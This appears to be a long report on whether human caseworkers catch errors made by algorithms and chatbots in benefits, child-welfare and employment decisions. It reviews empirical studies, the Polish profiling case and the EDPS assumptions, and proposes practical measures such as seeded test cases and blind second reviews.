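Kovač can check every figure against her own payslips, and she can appeal against the lower amount if she thinks Marta has misread article 12. The letter tells her separately that software flagged the claim, because she should know this, but the decision doesn't depend on the flag. If Marta had skipped the phone call, she might have written "Undeclared income above the limit, voucher stopped", and Kovač would have had to guess which income the city meant.

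The review takes Marta 35 minutes over two days. Before closing the claim, she records that a back payment caused the flag, so that the people who maintain the software can count how often this happens.

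## How often people catch a system's mistakes

Marta caught the software's mistake because she read the payslips and phoned the claimant. Laws that require a human reviewer assume that caseworkers usually catch such mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) checks that assumption by comparing the human role set out in 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world with research on how people use algorithmic advice. Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Policymakers rarely cite evidence that these provisions work.

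### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green first claims that most people cannot do what these policies require of them. Police officers in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Some American judges, by contrast, frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is good. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

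Green also explains why oversight is so hard. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. The argument is strongest for forecasts, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, because nobody can look up the answer. It is weaker for facts such as income, which a caseworker can compare with a payslip.

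His second claim is that a promise of human review makes bad systems look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. A benefits agency could likewise buy a poor fraud model, promise that a caseworker will review each flag, and discipline the caseworker when a family loses its rent money. Even a perfect reviewer would not settle whether the agency should use the model at all.

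Green wants agencies to prove their case before they use a system. In the first stage of his proposal, the agency writes a report that justifies the system. Some uses should be off limits however accurate the software is. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how far it can trust the algorithm:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
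|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm is unreliable** | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |
| **Algorithm is reliable** | The algorithm can do most or all of the work | People decide, unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |

If staff will work with the software, the agency must test how well they perform together, first with members of the public, who are cheap to recruit, and then with the staff themselves. It must assume that oversight fails until these tests show otherwise, and it must keep monitoring after launch. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can reject the system. Green bases this stage on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. Under such a rule, Amsterdam's councillors could have vetoed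 Smart Check.

Green's evidence concerns whether reviewers make accurate decisions. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues argue in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024) that an accurate reviewer can still work against the purpose of the system. Suppose an employment service wants to give more training places to people returning from years of unpaid care. If a counsellor believes her job is to get as many people as possible into work this quarter, she will give the places to others. The paper proves that an agency can choose the wrong algorithm if it ignores how its reviewers behave, even when they can change only a small share of the recommendations. It recommends defining the reviewer's role and telling her what the agency is trying to achieve. This makes sense for training places, but the aims for deciding entitlement to a benefit have to come from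 the law, and an agency that also gives caseworkers a savings target may push them towards unlawful refusals.

It is also hard to decide what to compare human review with. A reviewer who catches half of a model's mistakes is a clear improvement on the model acting alone, but she may still refuse a larger number of honest claimants than she would have without the model. Green treats doing without the system as a real option, so the comparison with unaided review matters more to him. An agency that has already switched off its old process will probably compare human review only with the model acting alone.

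### Wrong advice about food assistance

The evidence closest to benefits work comes from a 2025 experiment in Los Angeles. For *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations that help people apply for SNAP. These caseworkers advise applicants but cannot grant or refuse claims. They also cover a dozen or more programmes, so they know each one less well than a specialist official would.

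Participants answered 45 multiple-choice questions about difficult SNAP rules, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group of 31 people had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions in advance and controlled how many were right, from 53% for the worst chatbot to 100% for the best, so the results still apply as language models improve.

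The control group got 49% of the questions right, while people with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, got 76%. On the questions where the chatbot could be wrong, the control group got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. About half of the people who would have known the answer seem to have abandoned it when the chatbot suggested a wrong one. The drop was largest on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%, but this figure is rough because only four of these questions were easy.

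The caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between the chatbot's actual accuracy and their estimate of it was 0.04, practically zero. They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. As a result, they also rejected a lot of good advice. On difficult questions, caseworkers with a perfect chatbot got 65% right, although they could have got every question right by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues call this an "AI underreliance plateau". A manager can't solve the problem by telling staff to trust the chatbot less, because they would then reject more of its correct answers too.

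The test was harder than real work because the researchers asked participants not to use search engines or other tools, so they could not check a rule when in doubt. They also had no client to question. The test was easier in that participants had no queue of people waiting, yet 37% still failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely.

Nava, which built the chatbot that the experiment was modelled on, also tried the chatbot in ordinary work in Los Angeles for 14 weeks. According to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, its use tended to decline. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Nava's own report by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, finds that newer staff benefit most. Newer staff may also be the least able to recognise a wrong answer, but the experiment found that years of experience made little difference to accuracy.

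### Child-welfare staff who saw the wrong score

Green himself cites one study in which public employees caught many of an algorithm's mistakes. The employees were call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should be investigated. Since August 2016, screeners there have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, based on data such as earlier welfare cases and criminal justice records. The system labels some of the highest-risk cases "mandatory", and screeners need a supervisor's consent to leave those uninvestigated.

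For a time, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so the system calculated some scores from incorrect data. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and examined what the screeners had done in 11,802 referrals.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were much better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Of the investigated cases in that range, more than half of those with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

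This is good evidence that experienced staff can disregard a wrong score, but not that they nearly always do. They still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, though some may have warranted investigation anyway, since a child whose true score was 17 could also be in danger. Also, most of the scoring errors were small.

Overstated risk is the mistake that matters most to an honest claimant, but outside the highest band, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable sign that screeners noticed overstated scores. This may be because everyone in child protection fears missing an injured child, so screeners look for reasons to worry. A fraud investigator who does the same will find reasons to worry about correct claims too.

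Two randomised trials show that a score can help child-protection staff overall. In *Better Together?*, which had a sample of 4,681, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave some workers access to an algorithm when they chose which reports to investigate. In the paper's 2026 version, access reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 21% and also reduced the agency's surveillance of Black children. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities grew.

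These trials are evidence against the claim that people and algorithms always work badly together. But better outcomes do not show how often staff caught a wrong score. A score that is right nine times in ten can improve outcomes on average even if staff always follow it when it is wrong. The trials also concerned where to send help and investigators, whereas an agency deciding whether to stop someone's benefit needs to know what happens when the score is wrong.

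### Advice that suits the reviewer

Besides automation bias, reviewers may show selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits their own beliefs or stereotypes. Reviewers who do this correct the system's mistakes for some people but not for others.

Three Dutch experiments tested both tendencies with a hypothetical decision about renewing teachers' contracts. The first two used 605 and 904 members of the public. Participants saw a prediction of how well a teacher would perform and other evidence that contradicted it. They followed the prediction no more often when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The researchers interpreted this as a lack of automation bias, but it is also consistent with people trusting bad advice from either source. In the second experiment, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if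 the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made Dutch officials unusually alert to discrimination. It is unknown whether that alertness has lasted.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system that predicted crime. They followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. This habit protects people when the officer's intuition is sound and the system is wrong, but it also prevents a fair system from correcting a prejudiced officer.

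In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a larger experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in 2023 with 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or repaid money in a game, so the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of the professionals worked alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans.

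The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those working alone slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. This is discouraging for laws such as the EU's AI Act, under which overseers are expected to stay aware of automation bias.

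Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and their own preferences still influenced their choices whichever AI they had. In later interviews, a small group said they would put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. They also complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Benefits office staff who take their idea of fairness from their employer will probably notice if managers praise only the money saved.

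Some experiments find that people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the public with cadets at West Point, the US military academy. Members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. These percentages are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right, so the share of wrong advice that people followed would be higher.

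### Why the results differ

The experiments do not contradict each other as much as they seem to, because their participants had very different chances of noticing a mistake.

| Study | Who took part | What they could check | What depended on it | Response to bad advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gosciak and colleagues | Non-profit benefits caseworkers | Only their own memory of the rules | A test result | Accuracy fell by 18 points |
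| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Child-welfare screeners in their real jobs | The phone call and the original records | A child's safety | Followed wrong "mandatory" labels somewhat less often than labels in general |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Personnel and bank staff | The same facts about applicants as the generic AI used | A few euros | Followed it as readily as fair advice |

Access to facts that the system lacks probably matters most. When the Allegheny system wrongly counted a family's earlier cases as zero, the screener could still open the correct record. The personnel and bank staff had no such facts. The researchers deliberately gave the AI only information that the participants could also see, and participants could disagree with it only by weighing the same six characteristics differently. A caseworker who sees only a risk score and the data behind it is in the same position.

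The screeners had also learned to decide without a score before the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people who start the job later will do as well, and we can't assume they will. An agency may get good results from human review in the first year because of skills that later fade as staff use the system. New caseworkers could learn some of these skills if they regularly decided claims without a recommendation.

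Judging a case before seeing the advice helps for a similar reason. It gives the reviewer something to compare the advice with, and Green accepts that it can improve decisions. But the Dutch police experiment suggests that if her first view is only a hunch about the claimant, she may use it to decide when to believe the system. Marta's first view was safer because she based it on eight payslips and wrote it down.

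Feedback would let people learn when to trust a system, but benefits caseworkers get little of it. If a caseworker wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant does not appeal, the file looks the same as a correct refusal. The caseworker may see 500 such files and become more confident with each. Seeing advice is not enough to learn how good it is, as the chatbot users showed after 45 questions.

De-Arteaga and colleagues review earlier research that links time pressure and complicated tasks to greater reliance on automated advice. The chatbot users spent a median of 37 seconds on each question, which is enough time to recall a rule but not to investigate. High stakes can make people more careful, but they also affect which mistake people try hardest to avoid. A reviewer who expects trouble for paying a fraudster, but none for refusing a cleaner, may try so hard to avoid paying fraudsters that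 they wrongly refuse the cleaner.

How much people rely on an algorithm also depends on the type of task. In the research the same paper reviews, over-reliance appears mostly in diagnosis, where there is a right answer that somebody could find, such as which part of an aircraft has failed. People reject algorithms more when the task is to predict the future. Checking whether a claimant declared all her wages is closer to diagnosis, so an agency has more reason to worry about caseworkers who agree too easily than about those who ignore the system.

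### How many honest claimants lose money

The fraud model in the earlier example flagged 11,200 of 100,000 claims, but 9,800 of the flagged claims were correct. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of those 9,800 flags, they penalise 490 people who have done nothing wrong. At 20%, they penalise 1,960.

The flags also include 1,400 claims that really are wrong. Suppose that reviewers correctly confirm 90% of those, or 1,260.

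| Correct claims that reviewers wrongly confirm | People wrongly penalised | All penalties | Share of penalties that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98 | 1,358 | 7% |
| 5% | 490 | 1,750 | 28% |
| 10% | 980 | 2,240 | 44% |
| 20% | 1,960 | 3,220 | 61% |
| 50% | 4,900 | 6,160 | 80% |

Most managers would be pleased with reviewers who wrongly confirm only 5% of the flags on correct claims and rightly confirm 90% of the flags on wrong ones. But more than a quarter of the people these reviewers penalise are innocent, because correct claims outnumber wrong ones by seven to one among the flags. If the 5% rises to about 13%, most penalties are mistakes.

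None of these studies measures this rate for welfare officials who check fraud flags, so the research doesn't show which row is correct. Reviews of the housing benefit claims that DWP's model flagged found two-thirds of them to be legitimate, so officials there did not confirm every flag. It is unknown how many of the remaining third were also legitimate. In Michigan, the unemployment agency later reversed about 44% of the fraud findings in which staff had taken part. That equals the share in the 10% row, but it does not mean that staff wrongly confirmed 10% of correct claims. Calculating their rate would also require the number of correct claims they had reviewed and cleared.

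The chatbot experiment suggests how low the rate of caught mistakes could fall. Imagine a caseworker who would clear 95% of correct claims if she saw no flag. If a false flag made her abandon the right answer as often as a false suggestion did in Los Angeles, she would wrongly confirm more than half of these false flags. This estimate is surely too pessimistic for Marta, who can read the file and use the phone, but it is quite believable for Peter, who has eight minutes and cannot see the bank statement.

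An agency therefore has no basis for assuming 5% until it has tested its own staff. To be more cautious, it could plan for 20%, which the studies neither establish nor rule out, and consider whether the system would still be worth having if 1,960 people lost money they were entitled to. If reviewers have little time or see only the data that the model used, the agency should also consider 50%. The Allegheny results give reason to hope for a much lower figure, but only where caseworkers have independent records and know how to use them.

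An average can also hide a group of claimants whom review hardly protects. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 flags on correct claims arose because one employer reported back pay as ordinary wages, and that caseworkers see only the same monthly total as the model. They might wrongly confirm 60% of these flags, or 600, and 5% of the other 8,800, or 440. The overall rate is then about 11%, but more than half of the people wrongly penalised work for one employer. Telling caseworkers to be more careful would not help these people, because the total on the screen looks right and caseworkers would need the payslip to see the error.

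The agency can estimate how often its own reviewers wrongly confirm a flag by mixing seeded test cases into their real work. Each test case is a flagged claim that the agency knows to be correct. It could copy old claims that investigators have fully checked and change the names. If reviewers clear all 60 claims in a test, the true rate is probably below 5%. If they wrongly confirm 12, it is probably between 11% and 32%. The test should include claims with back payments, shared addresses and other innocent facts that tend to look suspicious, because a test of easy claims would give a misleadingly low rate.

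## Giving caseworkers a real power to override

A caseworker who notices a mistake must also be able to change the result. Marta could keep Ana Kovač's voucher running because Norhaven's software allowed it, no supervisor had to agree, and her workload left time for a phone call. In an agency without these conditions, she might have found the same back pay and stopped the voucher anyway.

### What stops a caseworker who sees a mistake

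In some programs, such as Australian home care, the software doesn't let staff enter a different result, or managers forbid them to do so. A good contract can guarantee that the software allows overrides, but it can do much less about the other obstacles, which discourage staff from overriding results.

Many systems require written reasons only from a caseworker who disagrees. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes ten seconds, while an override takes six minutes because she has to write a justification and find a supervisor to approve it. If nine of the day's 60 recommendations are wrong, correcting them takes 54 minutes and accepting them takes a minute and a half. The supervisor hasn't read the file, so he has little reason to approve the override.

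Quotas also discourage careful review. According to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (which checks how EU institutions handle personal data), Robodebt's managers set targets that put the number of debt notices ahead of their accuracy, and many employees processed notices without reviewing them properly.

Fear of blame also discourages overrides. A caseworker who accepts a wrong recommendation can blame the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. The EDPS warns that an agency may also blame her for the system's failures, so her safest course is to agree and write as little as possible.

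Even after a successful override, the software may flag Kovač again at the next check if the employer's record still shows €2,610 as her ordinary pay for September, and the claim may go to a colleague who doesn't phone. Marta therefore needs a way to correct or annotate the data as well as change the outcome.

### Poland's three profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. The software took eight answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor asked another 16 questions in an interview. Each answer carried points. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range of help. Roughly a third of the unemployed were placed in the third profile. They could not use the regular programmes, and most job centres had little else to offer them. People could not appeal against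 their profile.

Counsellors made the final decision and could change the profile the software had calculated. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports from a 2015 ministry document that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 people, so this is between one and two changes per caseload. Almost half of counsellors (49.3%) had changed a profile at least once. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) gives a less precise figure of below 4%, from later research.

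One reason was that a counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, while one who accepted it did not. The ministry could also see every change, and the software displayed a green warning that it registered them all. Interviews were also short, averaging 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

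In its training material, the ministry told staff when they might change a profile. It gave the example of a person whose attitude did not match his answers, because officials worried that unemployed people would lie to get more help. This encourages counsellors to use the override against people they distrust and does little for people whose scores are too harsh.

Automation bias is a poor explanation for the counsellors' reluctance to override the algorithm. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), which draws on interviews, documents and statistics, found that they were reluctant even though they were critical of the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* cites a government evaluation in which 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Training the counsellors to be sceptical of computers would have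 achieved very little, because they already were.

Some counsellors worked around the software instead of overriding it. A question about what made it difficult to take up work had 22 possible answers, but homelessness and a criminal record were not among them. One counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a person whose main problem was having no address. Another strategy was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. These choices did not appear in the count of overrides, and the unemployed person could not see which answer the counsellor had ticked, so nobody could check whether the counsellors' discretion helped or harmed.

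The low override rate would be good news if the profiles had been right. But Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the Algorithms Misleading?*, found that the algorithm failed basic methodological standards, partly because its data were unreliable. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to produce shares it had chosen beforehand, first 20%, 60% and 20%, later 15%, 70% and 15%. A counsellor who thought someone belonged in a different profile was therefore in effect disputing how the ministry had divided the budget. Since there was no independent standard for the right profile, nobody can say how many mistakes counsellors corrected. If, for example, 5% of profiles were wrong and every change corrected a mistake, the 0.58% that counsellors changed would be about 12% of the mistakes.

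Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament, not a minister, should have specified which data the system used. The government abolished profiling the following year.

### How the workplace shapes oversight

Most research on automation bias concerns how people think. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, argues that researchers had neglected the conditions in which caseworkers supervise a system, and proposes a framework for studying those conditions. The framework combines research on how people use computers with the study of "street-level bureaucrats", the officials whose everyday choices determine what a policy means for the public. A mixed-methods study of Polish profiling then identifies four types of factors that shaped oversight: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology.

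The details of the Polish case can be sorted under those headings, though some would fit under more than one.

| Type of factor | Polish example | What an agency could change |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The ministry gave counsellors the last word but also wanted uniform results | Say in writing which aim comes first |
| Organisation | 234 people per counsellor, and managers who discouraged changes | Caseloads, targets and managers' instructions |
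| Professionalism | Some counsellors explained the questions, while others could simply read them aloud | Training, and a clear duty to reach one's own view |
| Technology | The software demanded reasons only for a change and warned that it registered them | Ask for the same reasons either way |

The framework explains why one system could work so differently from town to town. AlgorithmWatch describes places where the computer effectively decided and others where the score was only part of a wider assessment. But a study of one system in one country can't show how much each factor contributed. Nobody removed the green warning in half of the job centres and compared the results, so we don't know whether removing it alone would have changed anything.

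### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS paper examines twelve assumptions that make human oversight sound more dependable than it is, and gives an example against each. The right-hand column shows what kind of support each example provides.

| Mistaken assumption | The paper's example | Type of support |
|---|---|---|
| The system will meet only the conditions it was designed for | A Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky | One accident |
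| It will hand unusual cases to a person | A British symptom checker missed heart attacks | Regulator's and press reports |
| Its output does not influence the reviewer | Radiologists read mammograms less accurately when the AI was wrong | Experiment with 27 people |
| A decision is not automated if a person supervises it | Police in Durham often followed a score for reoffending | Observers' accounts |
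| The reviewer has the authority to decide | An advisory group could not change Britain's 2020 exam-grading algorithm | One case |
| People and machines do better together | Boeing 737 MAX pilots struggled to override a flight system | Two accidents |
| The reviewer has a workable way to override | Polish counsellors rarely changed a profile | Field research |
| Explanations improve oversight | Clinicians chose antidepressants less accurately when wrong advice came with a simple explanation | Experiment with 220 people |
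| Reviewers can make up for a bad system | A cancer tool recommended unsafe treatments that doctors had little time to challenge | A blog post |
| Reviewers know what to do | Basque police and judges lacked training on a domestic violence score | Academic case study |
| Reviewers are able to do it | A safety driver was watching television when an Uber car killed a pedestrian | Accident investigation |
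| Reviewers have the right intentions | Robodebt staff worked to targets for debt notices | Academic case study |

Only two of the twelve examples are experiments, and both come from medicine. The accidents show that an assumption can fail, but not how often it does. The exam-grading example also fits badly because the group advised on the algorithm and did not review individual grades. Its lack of power is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a caseworker reviews a decision.

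The Polish example is the most useful for a benefits agency because staff there hardly used their formal power to override. The EDPS sensibly proposes that if reviewers rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the agency should treat the system as though it were deciding alone and design its safeguards accordingly.

### Which advice rests on evidence

*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) offers advice on public benefits from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a network of advocates who fight cuts made with technology. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban drew on existing research, their own experience and a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and people who receive benefits. They admit that research has not settled which oversight techniques suit benefits, and that it is not yet clear what training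 staff need.

| Advice | Who gives it | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Let staff form a view before they see the output | Both | Experiments, though not on benefit claims |
| Show staff real failures during training | EDPS | An experiment on controlling industrial processes |
| Give staff enough time | Both | Research on aviation and the Polish case, neither of which sets a number of minutes |
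| Do not reward speed or punish overrides | Both | Interviews and case histories |
| Say how far staff may depart from a result and when they must justify it | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | Judgement, which fits the Polish findings |
| Show the original data beside the system's interpretation | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | Judgement, which fits the evidence from Allegheny County |
| Investigate a sudden drop in overrides | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | Judgement |
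| Consider deciding in the claimant's favour when the agency cannot review in time | Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban | A choice about who should bear the risk |

Advice based on judgement can still be good. De Liban spent years in court over the Arkansas home-care algorithm and knows how such systems fail. But an agency should be more willing to change a practice based on such advice if its own results are poor.

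Suppose an algorithm regularly sets too few hours of home care for people with cerebral palsy. Frontline staff could correct each case, but Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend that someone with more authority change the algorithm. Otherwise, a claimant's care depends on whether the caseworker handling the case knows about the fault.

### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies often use the override rate to show that their staff really decide, because the software can calculate it automatically. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations to grant or refuse, and 1,500 of them are wrong. Staff override 300, correcting 200 mistakes and replacing 100 right answers with wrong ones.

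The override rate is 3%, but staff have caught only 200 of the 1,500 mistakes, or 13%. They missed 1,300 and added 100, so 1,400 decisions are wrong. Their reviews have reduced the error rate only from 15% to 14%.

Other offices could report the same 3% with very different results.

| Office | Wrong recommendations | Corrections | New errors | Mistakes caught | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
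| A | 1,500 | 200 | 100 | 13% | 1,400 |
| B | 1,500 | 300 | 0 | 20% | 1,200 |
| C | 1,500 | 50 | 250 | 3% | 1,700 |
| D | 300 | 300 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Office D makes no errors, and Office C would do better without its reviewers. A minister who sees only the override rate can't tell the two offices apart. Setting a target for that rate would make things worse, since staff can reach any target by overriding at random.

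Figures on how often people agree with a system have the same problem. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS rightly says that this raises questions about whether officers judged for themselves, but those questions can't be answered without a count of how many recommendations were wrong.

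The override rate is still worth recording as a warning sign. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% in a month, the system may have improved, or a manager may have told caseworkers to stop overriding decisions. The reasons for overrides are more useful than their number. For example, 40 overrides over the same employer's back pay point to a fault that somebody can fix.

### Seeded test cases

The agency can learn how many mistakes staff catch by mixing test cases, for which it knows the right answer, in with their real ones. Security staff who screen bags by X-ray are already tested this way. A technique called Threat Image Projection inserts a fictional weapon or other threat into their images at unpredictable moments, and they learn at once whether they spotted it.

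A benefits agency can test whether caseworkers catch errors by giving them old, fully checked claims with wrong recommendations attached. Some should recommend refusing valid claims and others granting invalid ones, because staff may be good at catching only one kind of error. Suppose an office's 40 caseworkers receive 150 such cases over three months and correct 20. They caught 13% of the errors in the test, and their underlying catch rate is probably between 9% and 20%. The agency should also include a similar number of cases with correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who overrides everything would score perfectly.

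Each caseworker would see only about four of the wrong recommendations, which is far too few to judge her by. The agency should use the results to judge its own arrangements, and tell each caseworker privately what she missed. If it disciplines caseworkers over the results, they will spend their time guessing which claims are fake.

Seeded cases are harder to use in benefits work than in X-ray screening. A screener can see a planted weapon in the image, but a caseworker may have to phone the claimant to find a mistake, as Marta did, and an invented claimant can't answer. The agency can limit the test to mistakes that are visible in the documents, or have a colleague answer the number on the file. It must also make sure that no test case triggers a payment or enters the official statistics.

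### Blind second reviews

In a blind second review, another caseworker decides a real claim without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. The EDPS calls this the parallel form of the "four-eyes principle". In the sequential form, the second person sees the first decision and confirms or challenges it. That is quicker, but the first decision may influence the second person just as a recommendation would.

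The review must include claims on which the first caseworker agreed with the system, because the missed mistakes are among them. Office A has 9,700 of these. Suppose second reviewers decide a random 400 of them, along with all 300 overrides. They find that 54 of the 400 agreed decisions (13.5%) are wrong, which suggests about 1,310 missed mistakes in total, and that 200 of the overrides were corrections. The estimated catch rate is 200 out of 1,510, or 13%, and the true rate is probably between 11% and 16%. At 35 minutes a claim, the review takes about 410 hours, but without it nobody at Office A would know about the missed mistakes.

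A second reviewer who sees the same false income figure as the first will reach the same wrong decision, so the second reviewer needs the original documents and permission to contact the claimant. When the two decisions differ, a third person should look at the claim. If experienced people still disagree, the cause may be an unclear rule rather than a mistake by either caseworker.

The EDPS points out that sampling usually happens after a decision has taken effect and does not protect claimants outside the sample. The agency can review sampled refusals before it sends the letters. When reviewers find a mistake, the agency should search for other claims affected by the same cause.

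These measurements may also help the agency in court. European law does not accept a token human role, but *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) acknowledges that nobody has fully defined what makes an intervention meaningful. A tested catch rate is better evidence that the caseworker's role is meaningful than a job description is. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that without continuous, rigorous assessment, human oversight could make matters worse for the people affected. Office C is an example of how that could happen.

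### Does free override bring back inconsistency and bias?

The case against letting caseworkers override as they please is serious. If 40 caseworkers can each depart from a recommendation, they may apply the law to similar claimants in 40 different ways. The Polish ministry introduced profiling partly because it thought counsellors' choices were arbitrary and varied between regions, and Australia's health department removed assessors' discretion for similar reasons. Overrides can also bring prejudice back into a decision, as with the American judges whom Green discusses.

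It is better to let caseworkers override the system, and make all their decisions equally easy to check, than to forbid overrides. If overrides were forbidden, every office would repeat the system's errors.

The first step is to have caseworkers record the decisive fact, the document that proves it and the rule that applies, whether or not they agree with the system. If only overrides need reasons, caseworkers can clear their queue faster by agreeing. But staff who must write an essay for every decision will paste in the same sentence each time, as Ines did after her workload grew. Three short fields are enough for most claims. Refusals need fuller reasons, whether a person or the system proposed them, because the work a decision takes should depend on how it affects the claimant.

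The agency then reviews samples of both agreements and overrides. Office A's reviewers looked at every override because there were only 300. Reviewing them all is acceptable for measuring the office, as long as the reviewers don't pass caseworkers' names to line managers. If each override led to a conversation with a line manager, staff would soon learn to avoid overriding.

Overriding the algorithm should require no more supervisor approval than following it. An agency that wants a supervisor to sign off on some decisions can pick them at random or by how serious the consequences are, such as every decision that stops a family's whole income. It should not pick them because the caseworker disagreed with the algorithm.

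An agency can also use seeded cases to test for prejudice by varying only the claimant's name, as researchers did with Florida's welfare staff. If caseworkers correct wrong refusals more often for one group than for another, the problem lies in how they use the override. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to track when and how staff intervene, to spot unfair use of the power. Neither they nor the EDPS cites a trial in a benefits office showing that such measures keep bias out. An agency that adopts these measures should check its own figures after six months and be prepared to narrow the power if the figures show bias.

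### A list for the manager

A manager can check much of this in a day or two, with a test login, a stopwatch and last month's log.

1. **Steps.** Accept one recommended refusal in a test copy and reverse another. Neither should take noticeably longer.
2. **Authority.** Find the written instruction that tells caseworkers how far they may depart from a recommendation. If it doesn't exist, write it.
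3. **Reasons and approval.** Check that the software asks for them on the same terms whether the caseworker agrees or disagrees.
4. **Time.** Divide a caseworker's daily hours by the number of claims she receives, then time 20 careful reviews. If the reviews take longer, cut the workload.
5. **Targets.** Remove any that reward an individual for closing, refusing or saving more.
6. **Blame.** Ask five caseworkers what happened to the last person whose override turned out to be wrong. If they don't dare to answer, that is the answer.
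7. **Data.** Correct a false income record in the test copy and run the next data match. The old figure should not come back.
8. **Workarounds.** Ask staff what they tick when none of the answers fits, and add the missing answers.
9. **Catch rate.** Ask for the latest results from seeded test cases, with wrong refusals and wrong grants shown separately. An agency without any doesn't know whether its reviewers catch mistakes.
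10. **Second reviews.** Check that the sample includes agreements and that reviewers see neither the recommendation nor the first decision.
11. **Fairness.** Compare overrides by office and by group of claimants, including which way they went.
12. **Repairs.** List the five most common reasons for overrides last quarter. Each should have a named person who has the power to fix the cause and a date for doing it.

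## AI checks on food assistance as a worked case

Some American states now use AI to check claims for food assistance (SNAP) and say a caseworker still decides each claim. About 36 million people receive SNAP, according to Blake. States run the programme, while the federal government sets the rules and has until now paid for all the benefits.

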